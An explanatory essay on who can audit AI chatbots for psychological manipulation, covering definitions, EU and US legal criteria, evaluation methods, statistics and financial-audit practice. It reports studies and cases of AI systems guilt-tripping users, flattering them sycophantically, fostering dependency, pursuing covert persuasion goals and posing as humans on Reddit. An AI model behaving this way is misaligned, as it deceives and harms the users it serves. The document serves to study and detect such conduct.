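# Who is qualified to audit AI systems for psychological manipulation

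## What an audit for psychological manipulation has to establish

Psychological manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. A chatbot can manipulate in ordinary conversation, for instance by flattering a user into trusting bad advice or by claiming to have feelings that the user is afraid to hurt. An audit for psychological manipulation examines whether an AI system does this to its users. US state attorneys general have asked AI companies to accept outside audits of roughly this kind. The European Union has banned some manipulative AI systems, and California has a law on chatbot audits. But no established profession does this work, and an expert who can prove one thing about manipulation often cannot prove another, so whoever appoints an auditor must first decide what the auditor should prove.

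### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from two other ways of getting someone to do something, rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion offers reasons, evidence and sound argument. Coercion makes the consequences of refusing so bad that no reasonable person would refuse. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) quotes Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

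Researchers disagree about how manipulation influences people. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Noggle objects that much manipulation is not hidden. People generally know when they are being nagged, pressured by peers or guilt-tripped. The same is true when a companion chatbot begs its user not to log off, and an auditor who looked only for hidden influence might be unable to count the begging as manipulation.

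Noggle's early account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, a misplaced fear or unwarranted guilt. This fits gaslighting but doesn't explain nagging well. Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers nagging but leaves out misdirection. Some combine the two accounts, so that either trickery or pressure counts as manipulation. The combined account is less tidy but probably the safest for an auditor, since chatbots can both trick and pressure people.

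An auditor cannot measure manipulation by counting the emotional sentences in a model's replies, because not all appeals to emotion are manipulative. Few people would call graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body manipulative, for example, even though they work on feelings and may add no new information.

Deception is narrower than manipulation because it works by planting a false belief, and someone can exploit another person's grief without lying. Nudging is harder to classify. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave that name to subtle, non-coercive influences meant to help people choose better. The break reminders that ChatGPT shows in long sessions are an example. Some nudges only make information clearer, but others exploit known biases. Patients are more likely to accept an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than the same operation described as having a 10% fatality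 rate. Defenders of nudging reply that a surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. Noggle answers that a passenger on a packed subway car cannot help bumping into people but may not use the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. A company might argue, correctly, that every chatbot reply has to be framed somehow, but that does not excuse choosing the frame that best exploits the user.

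Most of these definitions assume a human manipulator, and many of them require an intention. Nobody can easily show what a language model intends, or whether it intends anything. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, offer a definition that does without it. The authors, most of them at Google DeepMind and Susser among them, call an output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

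- it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do;
- it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information;
- it is likely to subvert or degrade the user's decision-making.

They add a long list of features to look for, including flattery, fake expertise, gaslighting, threats and claims to human feelings, but finding one of these does not by itself establish manipulation. They think personalisation does little harm on its own, because fitting a sound argument to someone's circumstances is part of arguing well, but that it becomes dangerous when a model aims frightening messages at an anxious person. They also concede that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session, and two competent people could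 label the transcript differently.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Suppose a woman tells a companion chatbot that she is logging off to have dinner with a friend. The chatbot replies that her friend has never really understood her, and that it will be miserable until she comes back. She rolls her eyes, closes the app and has a pleasant evening.

The reply was manipulative, but it failed. El-Sayed and colleagues would still count a process harm, which is the wrong done by using manipulative means on someone, whether or not the manipulation works. The reply caused no outcome harm, which is the damage done when a manipulated person changes a belief or an action in a way that hurts them. A lonelier user might have stayed in that night and on later nights, and lost the friend.

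El-Sayed and colleagues also use "outcome harm" for damage that follows from honest persuasion. For example, a chatbot might give someone good reasons to eat better, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. That would be a serious safety finding, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot had manipulated the person.

The same paper argues for concentrating on process rather than outcomes. Outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to track calories, for example, can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Outcomes also have many causes, whereas there is wide agreement that manipulating people wrongs them. This is a good argument for a developer deciding what to train out of a model, but a weaker one for a regulator, who may have to prove harm. Finding manipulation also doesn't settle whether it was justified. Many philosophers hold that manipulation is always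 a wrong but that weightier considerations can sometimes justify it. A reply that used guilt to keep a suicidal user talking until help arrived might be such a case.

### How an audit differs from an evaluation

In a first-party audit, a company's own staff examine its system. In a second-party audit, a contractor working for the company or a customer checking a supplier examines it. In a third-party audit, the examiner is a body outside the company, its contractors and its customers. Companies often pay for third-party audits of themselves, as they do for the audit of their accounts, so it is also useful to know who paid the auditor.

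Anyone who tests a model is an evaluator. Testers who run 1,000 simulated conversations and find guilt trips in 60 of them have carried out an evaluation, perhaps a very good one. An audit also needs a criterion fixed in advance, such as "no guilt trips when a user tries to leave", and enough evidence to judge the system against it. The auditor then has to state a conclusion and answer for it to the people who rely on it.

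Companies' descriptions of outside reviews can blur whether those reviews are audits. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports OpenAI's statement that it works with external experts who review its policies and its model's behaviour. The statement does not describe an audit, because it mentions no criteria, no conclusion and nobody answerable for a conclusion, though the experts' work may still be valuable.

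Who is competent to judge also depends on the criterion. If the rule is that a chatbot must not claim to have feelings, a careful reader with a clear definition can check the transcripts. If the rule is that a chatbot must not influence users in ways they fail to notice, an experimental psychologist has to find out what users notice. If the rule is that a chatbot must not make users more isolated, the auditor needs evidence about users' lives over months and the training to weigh it, such as a clinician's or an epidemiologist's.

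### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law supplies the most developed criterion. Article 5(1) of the EU AI Act prohibits selling, deploying or using certain AI systems, including some that manipulate people (point (a)) or exploit vulnerable people (point (b)). Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, though some of the Act's other deadlines have since moved. For example, an amending package called the Digital Omnibus gave generative AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet one set of duties (DLA Piper, 2026).

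Under point (a), a system is prohibited only if it uses a technique that is subliminal, meaning that it operates beyond a person's consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". An auditor can look for such techniques in the system's replies, the instructions its operator gave it and design documents. The word "purposefully" is hard to apply because a model can pick up manipulative behavior in training that nobody at the company wanted. A lawyer would need to judge whether the ban covers that behavior.

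The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A transcript cannot show what someone would otherwise have done, but a randomised experiment can show the average effect on a group by comparing people exposed to the technique with people who were not. It is much harder to prove the effect on a single complainant.

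The last element is significant harm, which the system must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, to the person concerned or to others. A 2023 version of the clause, quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, had the same structure but used "likely" instead of the adopted text's "reasonably likely". The reply about dinner would not meet this test by itself, because the woman did not change any decision and was not harmed. An auditor would have to assess whether the same behaviour is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to other users.

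Point (b) concerns systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The auditor must still show distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but need not show a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. Instead, the auditor needs knowledge of the vulnerable group, such as how a twelve-year-old or an adult with an intellectual disability understands a machine that expresses affection. Loneliness is not itself a listed vulnerability, although it may accompany old age or disability.

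A company or a regulator can use Article 5 as the criterion for an audit, though the article does not require anyone to commission one. The auditor would need to be able to give evidence on every element of the article.

### Harmful manipulation in the EU Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and other products. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. One part of it, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), covers the most advanced models. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), an appendix to the chapter singles out harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Companies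 that sign the Code must develop scenarios of how each systemic risk they identify could arise in the real world.

An auditor assessing "systemic" risk under the Act looks for dangers from highly capable models that can spread at scale and affect such things as public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. ALLAI gives harm to democratic processes as one example. A companion app that makes a few hundred people miserable could break Article 5 without posing a systemic risk, while a model that could tailor political falsehoods to millions of voters might pose one before it had misled anyone. Judging that possibility takes people who study elections, propaganda and mass persuasion, and a clinician's training is of little help.

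Practice under the Code is still developing. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where the signatories' taskforce was still discussing the identification of harmful manipulation scenarios. When the Code appeared, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* dated enforcement of the underlying rules to 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

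### The attorneys general's letter

In the best-known American request for audits, 42 Attorneys General (2025), including those of the District of Columbia and three territories, wrote to 13 companies on 9 December 2025. The recipients included Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with makers of companion chatbots such as Character Technologies and Replika. The offices of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the effort, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

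The signatories were worried about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user regardless of the facts or the user's interests. The letter instead defines a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by fuelling anger or urging impulsive actions. A "delusional" output is false or likely to mislead, and this includes the software posing as human. The Attorneys General linked such outputs to several deaths and to hospital admissions for psychosis, and warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking state law.

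In their eighth demand, the attorneys general say companies should submit their models to "independent third-party audits reviewable by state and federal regulators". They don't specify who would be qualified to carry out the audits, what criteria the auditors would use, how often audits would take place or who would pay for them. In a separate item, they ask companies to let independent third parties, "e.g., academics and civil society", evaluate systems before release. They name academics only for these evaluations, not for the audits. They also say that companies must not retaliate against the evaluators, who may publish without the company's approval.

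An auditor would also have trouble applying the letter's definitions. Under its wording, a chatbot that gets a date wrong has produced a "delusional" output, even though it has manipulated nobody. An auditor working from that wording could spend most of the budget on factual accuracy, which is a different speciality. Sycophancy is closer to manipulation, but the auditor would still have to sort cases by seriousness, since a model may agree too readily about a recipe or about a plan to stop taking medication.

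The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes. They did not mention audits in their first public reactions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company shared the attorneys general's concerns and was training ChatGPT to recognise distress and calm conversations down, according to Friedman (2025), *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that Perplexity said it led the industry in making AI more accurate, and that Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment. Companies may have answered the states in private.

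*OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for documents on matters including user retention and "model sycophancy". OpenAI said that it was cooperating. On 14 October eight states, five of which had signed the December letter, sued the company under their consumer protection laws. *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan) uses Arizona's complaint as a guide to the rest. In one count, Arizona alleges that OpenAI hid its use of "dark patterns", design tricks that work against the user, including sycophancy and human-like behaviour meant to foster dependency. Another count alleges inadequate testing. No court has ruled on these allegations, but they give an auditor a further criterion, which is whether the company told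 its customers the truth about the product.

### Three questions any audit must answer

Whichever criterion the auditor uses, a finding about manipulation depends on three questions of fact that have to be answered separately: whether the system uses manipulative means, whether those means work on people, and whether harm follows in real use.

A model's propensity is how often it uses manipulative means. An auditor can estimate this from conversations alone if the definition of manipulation is clear and the conversations resemble those that users have. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after they interact with the model, and measuring it requires human participants and a comparison group. Experiments at Google DeepMind have measured the two separately. This is useful because a chatbot could appeal to guilt in every second reply without influencing anyone, while another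 could do so once a month, at the right moment, and have a large effect.

Harm in real use is the hardest to establish. If a chatbot talks a study participant into a bad investment with play money, this shows that the technique works, but the participant has lost nothing. The tragedies that the Attorneys General listed involved real losses, but a list of cases cannot give the rate of harm, and so many people use chatbots that some would have suffered such losses anyway. To determine which harms the system caused, an auditor needs records of actual use, information about what happened to users afterwards, and someone trained to draw causal conclusions from both.

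## The tests such an audit uses and the skills each one needs

An auditor can answer these questions with four kinds of test: staged conversations with the model, experiments with human participants, analysis of real chat records, and clinical assessment of users followed over weeks.

### Staged conversations

The cheapest test needs no human users. An evaluator writes a few hundred scenarios, and a language model plays the user in conversations with the model being tested. Another language model, called a model judge, reads the transcripts and labels the manipulative replies. The test estimates the model's propensity to manipulate.

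In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 such scenarios, ranging from shopping advice to emotional support, on each of 13 models. Their judge scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, including false urgency, faked authority and emotional blackmail. Four models, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points out of 150. Flattering feedback was one of the three most common strategies. Flat denial of facts never appeared in the 13,000 conversations, so an auditor who looked only for this crude form of gaslighting would have found nothing.

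GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, served as both the simulated user and the judge. Yue and colleagues report that the simulated user's resistance fell as manipulation rose, with a correlation of about −0.89. But they measured how GPT-4o reacts to other language models, and a real person might have laughed, lost patience or closed the app.

Results also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, so an evaluator who leaves it out is testing a different product from the one customers get. When Yue and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 goals such as keeping the user talking or making the user more dependent, its scores for fostering dependency and for emotional blackmail rose. When they did the same with GPT-5.4, the simulated user's resistance barely changed.

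Sycophancy scores are just as sensitive. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses 390 scenarios in which a simulated user presses for agreement or praise over five messages. With an ordinary prompt, the failure rates of eight recent models ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). A prompt to put accuracy first cut Gemini's rate to 7%. But on a separate set of 110 scenarios about users' feelings, the same prompt raised Gemini's failure rate from 5.5% to about 42%, mostly because the model ignored or misrepresented what users had told it about themselves. An auditor who scored only sycophancy would have recorded the improvement and missed the increase in other failures.

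In the same study, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, so a test of single questions would have missed nearly all of them. Evaluators also disagree about what to count as sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes ELEPHANT, a benchmark of excessive deference to a user's self-image, in which a judge marks whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise. Pulipaka and colleagues object that this can count deserved sympathy as a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes another approach, SycoDrift, which labels each of the user's claims for validity and stakes so that the judge can tell proper agreement from flattery.

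These percentages don't measure how often real users encounter the behaviour. Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed, which makes the test demanding but inflates the failure rate. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the eight models they compared, so its 42% result probably looks worse than it should.

A professional evaluator of language models can build the simulator and run the conversations, but will usually need a psychologist or another specialist in influence to define the manipulation tactics. The evaluator will usually also need someone who knows the subject of the scenarios, because a software engineer may not notice that a chatbot has pushed a pensioner towards an unsuitable fund.

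### Checking the model judge

People can't read tens of thousands of transcripts, so a model judge labels them, and the result depends on how accurate that judge is. To check it, an evaluator has at least two trained people label a sample of replies without seeing each other's labels or the judge's. The evaluator measures how well these raters agree, settles on a reference label for each reply and compares the judge's labels with it. The comparison gives the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are manipulative, and its recall, which is the share of manipulative replies that it flags.

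Simple percentages exaggerate inter-rater agreement when manipulative replies are rare. Suppose two raters read 100 replies, each flags 10 as manipulative, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If each had flagged 10% at random, both would have flagged a given reply 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would have passed it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). They would have agreed on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount possible:

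κ = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these raters agree less often than they would by chance. Between them they flagged 20 replies as manipulative, but they didn't agree on any of the 20.

Agreement between sycophancy judges and human raters varies a good deal across published checks. The judge in *PersistBench* (2026) gave the same pass-or-fail verdict as human raters on 78% of 50 samples, but the corresponding kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.54. Pulipaka and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.75 between their judge and human labels, compared with 0.60 between the humans themselves. The judge's figure fell to 0.63 on a held-out set of transcripts.

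Who the raters are also matters. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), a pilot study, used three raters, two of them its own authors, to label 48 invented exchanges. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) used three trained raters from outside the author team, who labelled 70 conversations blind. It also repeated the scoring with a judge model from another company and checked whether GPT-4o, the main judge, favoured its own replies. An auditor should take at least the precautions used in the second study.

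Even a careful check can perform very differently on easy and hard cases. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a judge to detect eight manipulative tactics. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by university professors. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched lay raters only 57% of the time. Experts labelled a few of these hard cases, and their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance, was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with lay raters. The team infers that the judge is closer to expert opinion than lay people are, which may be true, but 0.15 is very low, and a company contesting an audit would bring it up.

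A specialist in measurement, such as a psychometrician or a social scientist who has run large labelling projects, should check a judge. Even clinicians disagree about chatbot replies, so a clinician's label is not automatically correct.

### Experiments with people

Akbulut and colleagues point out that benchmarks that use staged conversations, such as DarkBench (2025), cannot measure efficacy. DarkBench tests for dark patterns, including sycophancy and attempts to retain users. Akbulut's team therefore ran nine experiments with 10,101 people on Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

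Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The question might be whether police should use live facial recognition, how to split money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements to prefer. The experimenters then assigned people at random to three groups:

- One group chatted with a Gemini that had a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
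- Another group's Gemini had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it had orders not to deceive people or invent facts.
- The control group read cards whose arguments leaned towards one side.

Everyone then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser or giving up part of a cash bonus. The funds, supplements and charities were made up, which participants learned at the end. Experiments like this need ethical approval because they deceive people.

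A model judge searched the public policy chats for appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning of other groups, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings or their own perception. Gemini used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal. A company's model can therefore manipulate without being told to, so an auditor reading a system prompt should look for sales or engagement targets as well as improper instructions. Flattery was not on the list, so an auditor concerned with sycophancy would have to add it.

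The team also ran staged versions of these conversations, with a language model in place of the participant. The rates were 64.5% and 22.3%, more than twice as high as with real people. An auditor who had only the staged version would have overestimated how often the public encounters these tactics.

The efficacy results below come from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or the cards. "Firmed up" covers people who began neutral or on the same side and moved at least halfway to full agreement.

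| Domain and outcome | Slanted cards | Gemini with a covert goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: firmed up | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated part of bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: firmed up | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested part of bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
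| Health: firmed up | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where it changed both opinions and spending. On public policy, it changed opinions and persuaded more people to sign petitions, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. In health, only the version told to manipulate made more people change sides than the cards did, and the version with a covert goal strengthened fewer people's existing opinions than the cards did. An auditor who tested only health might have cleared the model.

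The cards may be part of the explanation. In the health experiments, they looked like focus group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which made the chatbot look weaker. An experimental psychologist should choose the comparison, because that choice can decide the result.

Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but the share of people who changed sides on policy was 49%, compared with 46% without that instruction, and the difference was not significant. People were less likely to move toward the chatbot's position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it maligned other groups. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not reliably predict how well it sways people. The results for individual tactics are only correlations, because the tactics were not randomly assigned. Gemini may have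 appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting. An auditor needs training in causal inference to spot this problem.

The lack of a significant difference is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 500 people in each group could have changed sides on policy. Suppose an auditor wants to distinguish a 25% rate of changed beliefs among chatbot users from a 20% rate in a control group. By convention the experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is

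n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% level and 80% power. That makes about 2,180 people for a single comparison. To distinguish 22.5% from 20%, the auditor would need about 4,200 in each group. An applicant who proposes to settle the matter with 50 volunteers has not done this sum.

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues also don't establish that manipulation in particular impaired people's decisions, which is a gap for anyone applying Article 5. The researchers counted every change of opinion, including changes that good arguments produced, and no group talked to a chatbot that argued its case openly. An auditor would have to add such a group to isolate the effect of manipulation.

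Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. On health and policy, participants in India were more likely to sign up or pay for something, though fewer of them strengthened their opinions. These comparisons pooled the experimental groups, and the policies differed by country, so they don't show how much more or less the chatbot itself influenced people in India. Still, British or American results may not hold in India, so an auditor of a product sold there needs Indian participants and researchers who know what signing a petition means to them.

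The auditor must also test the model that customers use, because a result for last year's model or a competitor's is weak evidence about it. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the persuasiveness of seven models on 19,145 participants and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

The information an experimenter gives participants can also change the result. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions. Persuasion fell on all 60 policy issues in the study. An auditor who explains the purpose too fully on the consent form may therefore weaken the effect the test is meant to measure.

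Asking people whether a chatbot manipulated them can't replace a control group. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. People who heard arguments for a conspiracy theory rated the chatbot as more informative than those who heard arguments against one, and reported more trust in AI. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI agent that secretly favoured one of two defensible choices at each step of an analysis. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, and more than half felt the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. The agent argued honestly, so this was not manipulation, but even these specialists' own accounts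 would have been a poor guide to its influence.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by observing choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people pick an e-book through a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so they could count how often people picked a sponsored book, regardless of why those people thought they had chosen it.

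### How long a test should run

Most of these experiments take one sitting, but a chatbot may influence its users over months. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

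Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) had argued a week earlier that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world.

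So a longer test may find a smaller effect, because people in ordinary use may rarely raise the subject. The auditor of a long test should record how often each user encountered the tactic, to distinguish a tactic that failed from one that users rarely saw. A single forced conversation is still useful for showing what the model can do to someone who stays and listens.

I would be wary of extending the result to companion chatbots. Economic policy comes up in only some conversations, but a chatbot can flatter a user or make them feel guilty about leaving in any conversation. Small effects also matter more when a product has hundreds of millions of users, and detecting them takes large samples. A simple comparison would need roughly 13,600 people in each group to reliably detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, although measuring attitudes beforehand can reduce that number.

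Even a short experiment should include a follow-up measurement. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, participants remained less confident in their own views for up to 21 days.

### Real chat records

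Chat records show what a product said to its customers under the system prompt and memory settings actually in use. An auditor with access to these records samples conversations, has people or a model label them, and estimates how often manipulative tactics occur and which users encounter them.

A rare public example comes from Reddit, where unnamed researchers had AI accounts debate users who did not know they were talking to software. The researchers stopped after an outcry, and Reddit later allowed moderators to release the AI's comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the identities the accounts assumed and how they signalled authority, among other things. This kind of analysis can establish which tactics a system used on real people, but without a comparison group it cannot establish that a tactic changed anyone's mind.

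Even a good judge can overestimate how common a rare behaviour is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, and the judge catches 94% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 19 manipulative replies and 49 harmless ones. The auditor would then report a rate of 6.8% instead of 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies would be harmless. To correct the estimate, human raters have to check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged replies.

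The result also depends on whether the auditor counts replies, conversations or customers. If one reply in 200 is manipulative and such replies occur independently, a conversation with 40 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one. A company and a critic could therefore truthfully report rates of 0.5% and 18% for the same system. Heavy users also dominate any sample of messages, so an auditor who wants to know how many customers are affected has to sample customers.

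An auditor can sometimes learn from company records how a product change affects users, because companies often try a new version on a random share of users first. If those users write longer farewells and come back sooner than the others, the new version is probably the cause, although more use does not by itself show harm. The work needs a survey statistician to design the sample, because a psychologist who reads a hundred striking transcripts can explain what went wrong in them but cannot tell how common such cases are. It also needs a data engineer who understands how the company stores its logs and someone trained in causal inference.

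### Following users over weeks

In a good follow-up study, users first complete standard questionnaires on topics such as loneliness, mood, sleep and spending. Clinicians interview at least some of them, ideally without knowing which version of the chatbot each person uses. The researchers repeat these assessments over weeks or months and compare the changes with those in another group.

Without random assignment, the comparison can easily mislead. Lonely people may use a companion chatbot more because they are lonely, so heavy users would look worse off even if the chatbot helped them. Velez and colleagues show that researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots for eight weeks, though they measured political attitudes rather than health. An auditor could randomly give one group the ordinary product and another a version that never discourages users from leaving.

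People also drop out, and those who become unwell or very attached to the product may be the most likely to leave. If 30% drop out, a study that needs 1,090 people per group at the end must recruit about 1,560 per group at the start. Recruiting more people does not remove the bias caused by who leaves.

The most serious harms are too rare for most studies to detect. If a chatbot caused a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000, researchers would have to follow about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and far more to show that the chatbot had caused it. They can therefore learn very little about such a risk from a trial with 500 people and no hospital admissions. The evidence has to come from medical records or careful investigation of individual cases.

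An epidemiologist or a clinical trial specialist should lead this work, together with clinicians who can assess the conditions being studied and respond if a participant is in danger. None of them needs to know how a language model works, but someone on the team must track changes to the product, since a company may replace the model halfway through the study.

### Which skills to look for

The table sets out whom to look for and what evidence of competence to request before an appointment.

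| Test | Who should lead it | Who else it needs | What to ask a candidate for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged conversations | A specialist in evaluating language models | A psychologist or other specialist in influence; an expert in the subject of the scenarios | Multi-turn tests run with the product's real system prompt |
| Validation of a model judge | A psychometrician or specialist in labelling studies | Trained raters from outside the team | Kappa, precision and recall on a fresh sample that includes hard cases |
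| Experiments with people | An experimental psychologist | A statistician; researchers from each country concerned | A sample-size calculation and a reasoned choice of control group |
| Real chat records | A survey statistician | A data engineer; a specialist in causal inference; human raters | A sampling plan and a correction for the judge's errors |
| Follow-up over weeks | An epidemiologist or clinical trial specialist | Clinicians; someone who tracks changes to the product | A comparison group, a plan for dropouts and a procedure for emergencies |

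## What financial auditors can and cannot supply

Financial auditors don't need to lead any of these tests, but they regularly sign formal conclusions that strangers will rely on and might sue over, which few researchers or clinicians have ever done. Accountancy firms have also begun auditing the largest online platforms for risks that include harm to users' mental well-being, which gives readers a record to judge them by.

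### How auditors make an opinion reliable

An investor who reads a company's accounts has usually never met the auditor and cannot repeat the work, so the profession holds auditors to account in several ways. Auditors need a licence, which requires exams and supervised experience, and a licensing board can withdraw it. They follow written standards, so two firms auditing the same company should do roughly the same work. They keep working papers detailed enough that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could follow what they did and why. The firm then signs an opinion, and investors who lose money by relying on a careless opinion can sometimes sue. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of listed companies' audits and can penalise the audit firms.

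Financial auditors set a threshold, called materiality, above which errors would probably change the decisions of someone using the accounts. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, which gives $5 million for a company earning $100 million before tax. Small errors count towards the total, so an auditor can't ignore ten overstatements of $600,000, which add up to $6 million.

Auditors check a sample of invoices rather than reading every one. If 299 randomly chosen invoices contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the invoices are wrong, because if 1% were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Auditors often sample by value, which makes a $1 million invoice about a thousand times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one.

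### Reasonable and limited assurance

An auditor can offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for example that the accounts are fair in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mostly asking questions and looking for unusual patterns in the figures, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest a material error. A company could quote either conclusion in a press release, and many readers would not notice the difference.

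Accountants can give both levels of assurance on matters other than past accounts, such as a factory's carbon emissions. ISAE 3000, the international standard for this work, requires suitable criteria (relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable) but doesn't supply them. An auditor could probably apply a criterion such as "no guilt trips when a user tries to leave", but "no sycophancy" would be much harder to apply because even specialist evaluators disagree about what counts as sycophancy.

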